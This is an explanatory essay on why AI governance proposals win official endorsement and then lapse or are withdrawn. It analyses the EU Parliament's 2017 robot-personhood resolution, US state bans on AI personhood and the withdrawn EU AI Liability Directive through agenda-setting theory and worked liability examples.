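# Why AI governance proposals win official support and then disappear

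## What counts as endorsement, and what counts as disappearing

AI governance is the laws, government policies, international agreements and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is less than ten years old. Since 2017, parliaments, governments and summits have formally backed proposals for controlling AI and later withdrawn them, scaled them back or let them lapse.

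In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law would have required developers of such systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care against discrimination from February 2026. In August 2025 legislators moved the start to June 2026. By November 2026 the state had repealed and replaced the law, according to a notice on the law firm Eckert Seamans's website cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance. The idea may have survived the repeal, since the new law covers the same subject.

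Eight proposals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale: legal personhood for robots; an EU directive on liability for AI; rules that apply above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model); state bills against unsafe releases; federal licensing; a pause in training the most capable models; company promises to stop at dangerous capabilities; and, as a deregulatory comparison, a federal ban on state AI laws. The questions are why official support for them did not last and which of them really ended, since several survive in weaker form or came back in 2026.

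### The ladder of endorsement

Official endorsement means a formal act by a public body in favour of an idea. An open letter does not count, however many people sign it, and a company's promise counts only if a government takes it up. A minister's speech falls just short of endorsement, but it belongs at the bottom of the scale because so many endorsements begin with one.

| Step | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo |
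|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody | Silence, or a different speech |
| Non-binding resolution | Nobody; it is a request or an opinion | The body that received the request declines it or does nothing |
| Summit declaration | Nobody in law; signatories risk some embarrassment | The next host drafts a different text |
| Executive order | Government agencies, and companies only through powers the legislature has already granted | A later president's signature |
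| Bill passed | Nobody yet | A veto, where the executive has one |
| Law in force | Everyone within its scope | Another law, or a court ruling against it |

Official endorsements differ in their legal force, in how many people must agree to them, and in how easily they can be reversed. A US executive order binds agencies from the day the president signs it. A bill on a governor's desk binds no one yet, but it has already won a majority in two chambers, whereas the order needed only the president. A president can also revoke an order alone, as President Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's main order on AI. Regulations that an agency has issued under an order, after public notice and comment, are harder to remove, because the next administration normally has to go through notice and comment again.

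Resolutions are weaker than they look to outsiders, particularly in the EU. The European Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. The Parliament's 2017 resolution suggesting a legal status for robots was such a request, and it came to nothing without any repeal.

At the top of the ladder, a law can be in force before its duties apply. During that interval, companies have not finished paying for compliance and the public has not yet seen any benefit, so legislators can retreat easily. Legislators did so in Colorado, and in the EU with the AI Act of 2024. An amendment moved the EU Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

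Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) sets a stricter test than the ladder does, counting an idea as adopted only when officials choose it over its competitors and formally make it public policy. Speeches, resolutions and most summit declarations fail that test. This partly explains why AI proposals seem to vanish, because a number of them had reached the agenda but had never been adopted.

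### How an idea ends

An idea is abandoned when official work on it ends. The sponsor of a proposal may withdraw it before a vote. The European Commission can withdraw its own legislative proposals as long as the Council, where national governments sit, has not acted on them. A president or governor may veto a bill that the legislature has passed, though in Congress two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Legislators may repeal a law, or keep it and delete only the clause that contained the idea. Deletion is easy to miss because the headline is that the bill passed. Finally, an idea may lapse. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends dies without a vote against it, and officials stop discussing a summit pledge that has no follow-up.

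Postponement does not count as disappearance, at least at first. A duty with a new start date is still law, though a second or third delay makes it little different in practice from a duty that has been dropped. A proposal that survives in weaker form has not disappeared either. If a licensing requirement becomes a reporting requirement under another title, officials have given up the power to refuse permission but still receive information.

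Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, identified three things that can happen to a government organisation after the initial burst of interest: maintenance (it carries on with the same task), termination (the government abolishes it without replacing it) and succession (one or more new bodies replace it, aimed at similar problems or the same clientele). Colorado's AI law is an example of succession. In a succession, nobody has to argue again that the problem is a proper concern of government, so the debate is about cost and design.

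### Why issues rise and fall: Kingdon and Downs

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied health and transport policy in Washington to learn why an idea's time comes when it does, and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) clearly explains his answer, which describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials' attention shifts suddenly to a problem, often after a striking event, and soon shifts away. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions, revising one another's proposals until colleagues find them acceptable. Many of these solutions exist before anyone has a problem to attach them to. In the politics stream, elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups make politicians more or less willing to act.

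Marked change requires all three streams to meet in a policy window, and windows are short. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that people who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". In the chapter's example of American gun control, support for stricter laws can jump by as much as 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, and a bill takes much longer than that.

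Kingdon was explaining adoption. A natural extension to abandonment is that a policy window may stay open long enough for a declaration or an order but close before a statute is ready. If so, many ideas should stall on the lower steps of the ladder, and the drafts that become law should mostly be ones that somebody had prepared in advance.

Kingdon's framework is so flexible that it can fit nearly any outcome after the fact. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications of it, drawn mainly from a list that a leading specialist had picked to show the literature at its best. They found few with any real theoretical depth, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. They blame a low barrier to entry, since a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book. Saying that a proposal failed "because the window closed" therefore adds little to saying that it failed,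 unless the explanation specifies which stream moved and when.

Anthony Downs, an economist, was interested in the public more than in officials. Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) sets out an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages:

1. Pre-problem. The bad condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Objective conditions are usually worse now than they will be later, at the height of concern.
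2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events brings the problem to light, and people are confident that something effective can happen soon.
3. Realising the cost. It dawns on people that a solution is expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some are discouraged, some feel threatened, some are bored, and another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
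5. Post-problem. The issue sits in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some issues go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and not be exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Catastrophic risk from AI meets the first condition in an odd way, since the worst harms have not yet happened to anyone. It may not meet the third, because the press keeps getting new models to write about.

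Downs's most relevant claim about abandonment is that institutions and programmes created during a period of public enthusiasm "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. Peters and Hogwood tested this on 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. They report that in five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, but their counts for individual areas vary in how well they fit. Welfare fits well, with 7 events in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s. Transportation went from 20 to 37 to 22, but their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, so the yearly rate after the peak was if anything lower than in the decade before it. Education peaked in the 1970s by their table, which leaves no later period to compare. Still, in the areas with good data, bodies were replaced far more often than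 they were abolished outright. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of all events in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s.

This suggests that official endorsements of AI proposals will tend to be replaced if they have produced an office with staff and a budget, and will disappear more easily if they exist only as text.

### Seven explanations and how to test them

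Kingdon and Downs describe general conditions but do not identify who or what ended a particular proposal. The main possible explanations are expert backlash, industry lobbying, a framing shift and a capability surprise. Competing but more mundane explanations are a change of government, redundancy and weak legal form.

A dated sequence of drafts, letters, meetings and votes can rule out an explanation by showing that the supposed cause came after the effect. Confirming an explanation is harder, because officials who drop a proposal usually give a reason but choose a presentable one. A press release therefore deserves less weight than an amendment or a memo written at the time.

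Expert backlash is organised public opposition from researchers, lawyers or other specialists. It is a good explanation for a proposal's disappearance if the objections reached officials before they changed course and the later official text takes up those specific objections. The explanation is stronger still if legislators who had voted for the idea cite the objections when they switch. If the same experts had objected before the endorsement and were ignored, something else must have changed. The explanation is also weaker if an equally qualified group argued the other way and lost. Letters from academics with company funding could count as backlash or as lobbying, depending on who organised and paid for them.

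Industry lobbying, meaning efforts by companies and their trade associations to sway officials, is hard to identify as the cause of a reversal because it is nearly always present. Lobbying against a dropped proposal shows little if companies lobbied just as hard against proposals that passed. Better evidence would be a surge of lobbying shortly before the reversal, a deletion that matches a company's written request, or a final text that drops the expensive duties and keeps the cheap ones. Disclosure filings help, though they record money and subjects, not what anyone said in meetings. A split among the large companies, or industry's failure to get a measure it badly wanted, would be evidence against lobbying as the explanation.

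A framing shift is a change in what officials say a policy is about, for example from safety to competitiveness. Officials can make such shifts because most policy problems allow more than one reading. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this ambiguity and treat it as the condition that Kingdon's framework is meant to explain. The government-hosted AI summit was called a "Safety Summit" in Britain in 2023 and an "Action Summit" in Paris in 2025, but a change of name alone proves little. A framing shift can explain a change of substance only if the new vocabulary appeared first, preferably from the same officials. If the vocabulary changed only afterwards, it was a justification, and if it changed because different people were speaking, a change of government is the better explanation.

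A capability surprise is an unexpected advance in AI that changes the case for a rule or breaks an assumption in it. It resembles what policy scholars call a focusing event, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines as sudden, rare and harmful, but a capability surprise need not have harmed anybody. To count, the advance must have contradicted a recorded expectation, such as a forecast or a number written into the rule, and officials must have responded to it. It does not count if informed people expected it or if the rule was already being abandoned. An alarming new model might revive a rule, while a cheap and capable one might make the same rule look futile. Anyone who uses surprises to explain both outcomes has to specify beforehand which kind leads to which, because otherwise no evidence could prove the explanation wrong.

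The main evidence that a change of government ended a proposal is timing. If a proposal ends within weeks of a handover, along with unrelated policies of the previous administration, the election was probably the cause. If the government that endorsed the proposal also dropped it, the election was not the cause, and if the new government kept it for a year first, the election was at most part of the cause. An election can also set off the other causes, since a new government may frame the issue differently and bring a different set of lobbyists.

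A proposal is redundant if another law already does what it would have done. Officials like to give this reason for dropping a proposal, and it is unusually easy to check. The test is to compare what a person whom an AI system has injured or refused a loan could claim with and without the abandoned proposal. If the claims are the same, redundancy is a fair explanation. If the person has no claim under the remaining law, the laws did not overlap, though officials may have believed they did.

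The remaining explanation is weak legal form. A proposal may have disappeared because its endorsement bound nobody, or because one person could undo it. The ladder makes this testable across cases. If the explanation is right, proposals that stopped at resolutions and orders should have fared worse than enacted laws, and should often have ended without anyone deciding to end them. Repealed statutes and resolutions that later became law count against it. But governments tend to choose a declaration when they lack the votes for a statute, in which case thin support caused both the weak form and the early end. Only proposals with similar support and different legal forms could separate the two causes, and eight cases may not include such a pair.

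## Legal personhood for robots in the European Union

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. A pedestrian hit by a company's van can therefore sue the company itself rather than its shareholders. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist in the European Parliament, suggested that the most sophisticated robots could become legal persons too. The Parliament included the suggestion in a resolution in February 2017. In October 2020 it resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, and at least four US states have since passed laws against the idea.

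### What the Parliament asked for

Delvaux, the rapporteur (the member who drafts a report) for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, worried that robots that learn from experience may cause harm that nobody programmed or could have foreseen. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products requires a victim to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, but a robot that has learned to do something harmful may have no defect in the usual sense. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) therefore asked the Commission to study several ways of compensating victims, including making advanced robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", among them a duty to make good any damage they caused.

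The committee adopted her report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, as MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* reported. By then, committee members had weakened it considerably. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which is the committee's version, contained every change in this table, and the full Parliament kept them all.

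| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Text adopted in February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Specific rights and obligations | A duty to make good damage, "in the long run"; no mention of rights |
| A robot's own money | Its fund could receive investments, donations and payment for the robot's work | Nothing on income |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Other parties bear less responsibility | The robot's trainer bears more |
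| Basic liability rule | Strict liability (no need to prove fault) | The Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach |

The change on autonomy undid much of Delvaux's reasoning. In her draft, people became less responsible as robots became more independent, leaving some responsibility for the electronic person to take on. The adopted text gives that responsibility to the trainer. An electronic person without an income would also have had no obvious way to pay compensation.

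Newspapers simplified the story. After the committee vote, The Independent ran the headline *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘*, although members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were not about to make any such declaration. MacSurfer quoted "specific rights and obligations" as part of the approved text, but the committee had removed that phrase. Robohub's opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) argued that the report's most important proposal was a code of ethical conduct for robot designers, and called it a great shame that most coverage had led with personhood.

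The resolution itself, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is far more cautious than the headlines. In paragraph 59 MEPs asked the Commission, when it came to assess the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". They gave six examples:

- compulsory insurance;
- a compensation fund;
- limited liability for firms that pay into a fund or insure jointly;
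- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- a public register linking each robot to its fund;
- in the long run, electronic personality for the most sophisticated robots.

MEPs noted in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". The liberal group, ALDE, had asked for a separate vote on the words "at least at the present stage", and a majority kept them. MEPs deliberately left open whether this should change in the distant future, but they asked only for a study. The Commission could have fully satisfied paragraph 59 by examining electronic personality and rejecting it.

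The European Parliament passed the resolution as a whole by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of its official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the same count. The Parliament's own summary page, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. That count belongs to a vote listed two lines higher in the minutes, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a preliminary clause about who could be held strictly liable, and was apparently copied by mistake.

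The same minutes show that two identical amendments to delete the option of electronic personality failed by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions, so 15 MEPs could have removed it by changing sides. Support for the idea was much thinner than the final vote suggests. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* led with a different part of the report, Delvaux's call for a debate on a basic income, which MEPs had rejected by a similarly narrow margin. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate.

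### Who pays when a delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery company's robot has learned a shortcut along a busy pavement. It knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip and loses €200,000 in medical costs and earnings. The collision also breaks a €1,000 laptop. Nobody at the company was careless, and nobody can identify a defect in the robot. Under ordinary fault-based rules the pedestrian might recover nothing, though some countries' laws are more favourable to victims.

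With compulsory insurance, the company or the manufacturer must buy a policy before the robot goes out. The insurer pays the €201,000, and robot owners share the cost through their premiums. If a defect is found later, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But liability insurance covers only what somebody is liable for, so the scheme helps this pedestrian only if the law also makes someone strictly liable, a choice MEPs left to the Commission.

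A compensation fund can pay victims when a robot has no insurance, as similar funds do for victims of uninsured drivers. It can also limit what firms owe, since paragraph 59 would give limited liability to those who contribute. Delvaux had explained how this might work. Claims for property damage could not exceed the amount in the fund, while claims for injury would have no such limit. The pedestrian would then recover the €200,000 for the injury but might not get the full price of the laptop.

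If the robot is an electronic person, the pedestrian sues the robot. If it owns €50,000, partly from a company deposit and partly from delivery fees, it pays that amount and €151,000 remains. If the pedestrian cannot sue anyone else, the pedestrian bears the rest. If the pedestrian can sue the company for the shortfall, the company pays much as it would have without electronic personality. Legislators could require the company to give the robot enough money or insurance to cover any likely claim, but that would recreate compulsory insurance with the robot as the policyholder.

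Paragraph 52 of the resolution leaves this difficulty unresolved. The European Parliament insisted there that a future law must not restrict damages for an injury merely because a non-human caused it. A court could therefore award the pedestrian the full sum, but if the award were against the robot, the pedestrian could collect only what the robot owned.

Electronic personality would have one advantage for the pedestrian, who could sue a single, identifiable defendant without working out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the delivery company was to blame. A register of robots and their insurers, which was already on the Parliament's list, would provide the same advantage.

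### The open letter of 2018 and the case for limited personality

In April 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, led an open letter to the Commission against the electronic-personality option. More than 150 people signed, including specialists in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics, and some industry leaders. They objected only to this option and still wanted European rules for robots that would protect users and bystanders.

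They began with its premise. Supporters of a new status had assumed that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for damage by an autonomous, self-learning robot. The signatories thought this false, and blamed it on an inflated view of what even the best robots could do, a shallow understanding of machine learning, and science fiction. They then considered the existing legal models on which a robot's status might rest, and rejected each of them:

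- Natural persons. A robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- Companies. A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it. A robot, they argued, does not.
- Trusts, in which one party manages property for the benefit of another. These are complicated, would not solve the liability problem, and would still need a human trustee.

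Nevejans also told the news outlet Politico that personality would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

The human-rights argument is the easiest to answer. Jacob Turner, a British barrister who defended legal personality for AI in *Robot Rules* (2018), treated personality as a set of rights and duties that legislators can choose. A company, for example, can own a factory but cannot vote or marry. On this point, the signatories objected to something MEPs had not proposed. The Parliament's text gave electronic persons a duty to pay for damage and did not mention dignity or citizenship.

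Their claim about companies is also weaker than it looks. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, had argued some years earlier that US company law may already allow an entity with nobody behind it. A person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that software will direct it, and then withdraw, leaving the software in control. Other lawyers dispute whether every state's law would allow a company without members. Even so, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who opposed electronic personality in a 2017 article, accepted that the law could create it. They thought it unnecessary and dangerous, because people could use a robot to avoid liability and a victim would have no good way of holding the robot to account.

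Some defenders proposed a much narrower status. Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, rejected full personality and argued in 2018 for partial legal capacity. The law would recognise a software agent as acting on behalf of a person or company, which would be liable for the agent's wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's. This meets Nevejans's worry about escaping liability, because someone with money still pays. In the example, the pedestrian would sue the delivery company without having to show that a human there had made a mistake.

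Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, had earlier explored a model from Roman law, in which a master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with and limit his liability to roughly that amount. A digital version would encourage people to use robots without risking everything they own. Limited liability encourages investment in companies in the same way, and most people think the trade-off is worthwhile. But a bank that lends to a company can ask for a guarantee or charge more for the risk, while a pedestrian injured by a robot has had no chance to negotiate. The objection about escaping liability therefore seems right for injuries to strangers, and it is the best argument Nevejans and her allies had. Limited personality is easier to defend for contracts, where the other party knows what it is dealing with.

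### Did the letter end the idea?

The sequence of events makes this unlikely. Nevejans herself had already rejected robot personality in 2016 in the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned on Delvaux's draft. The committee softened the wording but kept the idea, and the Parliament then endorsed it despite her objection.

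MEPs heard objections to electronic personhood again on 15 February 2017, the day before the vote. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017) reproduces the debate in the speakers' own languages. Delvaux opened by stressing that robots were not human and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. Kaja Kallas, a liberal who later became Estonia's prime minister, warned against shifting all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction".

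Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, replied for the Commission without mentioning electronic personality or committing to new legislation. He listed EU laws that already covered robots and said the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and wanted wider consultation before drawing conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs".

The Commission sent its formal response on 16 May 2017, eleven months before the open letter. According to a summary by the law firm Covington & Burling in the National Law Review, the Commission would continue evaluating the product liability directive and look at risk-based liability regimes. It saw no need for the European robotics agency that MEPs had requested and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. Electronic personality does not appear in the summary. Later that month the European Economic and Social Committee,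 an official body that represents employers, unions and other groups, opposed any legal status for robots. It warned that makers would have less reason to be careful if their liability passed to the machine.

The Commission published its main policy paper on AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, about two weeks after the letter became public. In it, the Commission planned guidance on product liability and further study of gaps in the law, but did not propose electronic personality. Two weeks is little time to change a document that has to pass through many departments, and the Commission was continuing on the course it had described a year before.

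The detailed rejection came in November 2019 from an expert group on liability that the Commission had set up in 2018. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. The report argued that even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the law can generally assign the underlying risks to existing people or companies, and that where it cannot, new duties for them would be better than a new kind of legal person.

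They also considered a driverless car, an example much like the delivery robot. If the car were liable, somebody would have to give it assets or pay its insurance premiums. Victims would go after whoever benefited from the car if its assets were too small, and legal personality would be a formality if they were sufficient. The experts considered only liability, and took no position on whether company law should one day let an AI sit on a board. That June, a separate group of AI experts advising the Commission had already urged policymakers not to create legal personality for AI, arguing that it conflicted with human responsibility.

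Parliament followed on 20 October 2020 with its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. Paragraph 7 says that when AI systems cause harm, it is nearly always because someone has built, deployed or interfered with them, and that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". The resolution proposed that liability fall on the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the system's operation, with strict liability for high-risk systems. It passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, in a vote on the whole text rather than on paragraph 7 alone.

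MEPs adopted the letter's conclusion but not its main premise. The signatories had denied that liability would be impossible to prove, but in the same paragraph 7 the European Parliament accepted that opacity and autonomy could make it "very difficult or even impossible" to trace harm to a particular human decision. MEPs agreed with Delvaux about the problem but chose a different solution, which was to hold everyone who creates or controls the risk responsible. This is closer to the reasoning of the liability experts, whose report the resolution cites. The resolution also cites Nevejans's 2016 study but not the open letter, though this omission proves little because such resolutions usually list official documents.

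Voters had also elected a new Parliament in May 2019. Delvaux had left, and by 2020 the rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The election may have made the reversal easier, but it cannot explain why the Commission had shown no interest in 2017, when the old Parliament had also nearly removed the idea from the text.

The best explanation for the proposal's disappearance is its weak legal form. The Parliament had asked only for a study of a distant possibility, and no law could pass without the Commission, which had never favoured the idea. The letter came too late to cause the outcome, but it may have made it harder for the Commission to change its mind. Internal papers from 2018 could show whether officials discussed the letter. Expert opinion shaped the result mostly through advice that public bodies had commissioned.

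Only electronic personality disappeared. The demand for better compensation survived and led to the Commission's later proposal for a directive on AI liability.

### American laws against AI personhood

At least four US states have barred legal personhood for AI by law, rather than simply declining to grant it. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals and the weather. Tennessee has since passed its own ban.

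These lists show that robots were often not the main concern. Campaigners in several countries have won legal personality for rivers, and some people in Utah wanted it for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators who opposed such claims could easily add AI to the list. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced an Ohio bill in 2025 that specifically targets AI. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" in law, bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors, and leave responsibility for harm with the people and companies behind them.

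The argument for banning AI personhood is the same one Nevejans made about manufacturers, that a company should not be able to blame a machine it built and profits from. A statute settles the question before a judge has to. But the bans are partly redundant, because American courts were not moving towards AI personhood. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law, and ordinary liability law already treats software as something that people make and use.

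Laws that deny personhood to AI may also leave open the most practical route to the result they are meant to prevent. If Bayern is right, someone who wants software to own assets can put it in charge of a limited liability company. The company is then the legal person, and a law denying personhood to AI does not obviously affect it. A bare ban also doesn't help the pedestrian, because it rules out the robot as a defendant without establishing whether the owner, the manufacturer or nobody has to pay, which was Delvaux's original question. The Ohio bill at least addresses that question.

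A further objection is that AI systems might one day have experiences and interests. Some philosophers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think this is realistic enough to prepare for. Whether a system is sentient is a question of fact, so a legislature cannot settle it by declaring an answer, which is what the Ohio bill would do. The objection is weaker against a law that only bars personhood. Animals are not legal persons in any of these states, yet cruelty to them is a crime, and legislators could protect AI systems in the same way if they had reason to.

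## The EU's AI Liability Directive

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive, which would have kept each country's definition of fault and only made fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, before either the Parliament or the Council had voted on it.

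### The problem of proof

A person who sues for compensation in Europe usually has to prove that the defendant did something wrong, that there was damage, and that the wrongdoing caused it. If a developer trains an AI system carelessly and its output harms somebody, the victim can often see the output and the harm, but not how the carelessness led to the output. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) warned that this link could be excessively difficult or even impossible to prove, and that victims might give up on claims that deserved to succeed.

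They proposed two remedies. One was disclosure: a court could order the provider of an AI system (roughly, its developer) or its user to hand over evidence, even before the victim had sued. Several conditions applied:

- The system had to be high-risk under the AI Act, and there had to be grounds to suspect that it had caused damage.
- Anyone who had not yet sued must have asked the company for the evidence and met with a refusal.
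- The victim had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible.
- The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to consider trade secrets.
- Once a case had begun, a company outside it had to disclose only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.

If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

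Under the other remedy, a rebuttable presumption of causation, the court would assume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output unless the defendant disproved it. The claimant would still have to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator, for example, would not meet the first condition in a claim for physical injury.

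For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the judge found causation excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to open their records. It chose the least interventionist tools because businesses had objected to anything stronger. It left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the rules took effect.

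### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a 55-year-old accountant applies for a job at a company that uses AI to score applicants. The developer trained the system on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people and never checked for bias. The system automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60, and she gets 48. Younger former colleagues with weaker CVs get interviews, so she sues the developer.

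| What she must prove | Under national fault rules alone | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer was careless with its data | She needs records that she may have no right to see | A court can order disclosure, and presumes a breach if the developer refuses |
| The carelessness lowered her score | An expert has to explain how the model arrived at 48 | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely; the developer can try to disprove it |
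| The score cost her a chance at the job | She proves it | She proves it |
| The size of her loss | National law decides | National law decides |

She could sue the employer instead. Under EU discrimination law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer already has to prove there was none. But in *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer even hired somebody else, although a judge may hold the employer's silence against it. The directive's disclosure rule would therefore have helped her more than its presumption.

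The directive would not have helped her if a recruiter had read the score and then rejected her. Recital 15 excluded damage from a human decision that merely took an AI's advice into account, on the theory that such a decision is no harder to trace than any other. This is a large gap, since employers can easily have a person make the final decision, and that person may simply follow the score. Legal scholar Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) suggests that judges could have narrowed the exclusion by treating a decision as the machine's when the score had largely determined it.

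Mindy Duffourc, a private-law scholar, made a broader objection in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. Claimants would still have had to find someone at fault, and when an opaque medical system harms a patient, there may be no such person, in which case the directive would not have helped the patient.

### From proposal to withdrawal

The Parliament and the Council set the directive aside while they negotiated the AI Act, whose definitions it relied on. In July 2024 the Commission sent them a version updated to match the finished Act. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes national governments' diplomats as indifferent from the start. By early 2025 the Council had held only preliminary discussions.

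On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, again the Parliament's rapporteur, set out a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and on 3 February a six-week consultation began, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Eight days later the Commission adopted its work programme for the year. The annexes, the European Commission's *Anhänge zum Arbeitsprogramm der Kommission für 2025* (2025), list the directive among 37 planned withdrawals. The Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason and promised to assess whether to try another proposal or approach.

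Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*, a law-firm note, wrongly states that the European Parliament had adopted the directive in March 2024. The Parliament's own history of the file, *AI liability directive*, shows a first plenary vote planned for February 2026. The firm probably confused the directive with the AI Act, which the Parliament adopted in March 2024, or with the revised product liability directive, for which EESC's *Revision of the product liability directive* records a first-reading step on 12 March.

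Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies with 27 different national systems (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). His committee, Legal Affairs, objected by a large majority. It argued that talks had paused so that lawmakers could finish the AI Act, not because lawmakers disagreed, and the Conference of Committee Chairs (2025) relayed this argument to the Parliament's president in a letter on 8 May.

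Other MEPs welcomed the withdrawal. On 20 May the Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Voss's group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was split. His fellow German Andreas Schwab wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look again in two years, according to *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). On 12 June, *European Parliament looks set to ditch AI liability, patents bills* (Bertuzzi and Preiss, 2025) reported that the EPP, the largest group, would not challenge the withdrawal. That left Voss with little prospect of a majority.

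Sources date the directive's withdrawal differently because the Commission approved it months before publishing it. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 and states that the Commission had approved the withdrawal on 16 July. The Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* describes the majority as overwhelming and attributes it to solid opposition from the centre-right. The same committee had objected to the withdrawal seven months before the vote.

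### Did the EU already have such a law?

Opponents of the AI Liability Directive argued that the EU had just passed a better one, the revised Product Liability Directive. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. It also has its own disclosure rules and presumptions to help claimants.

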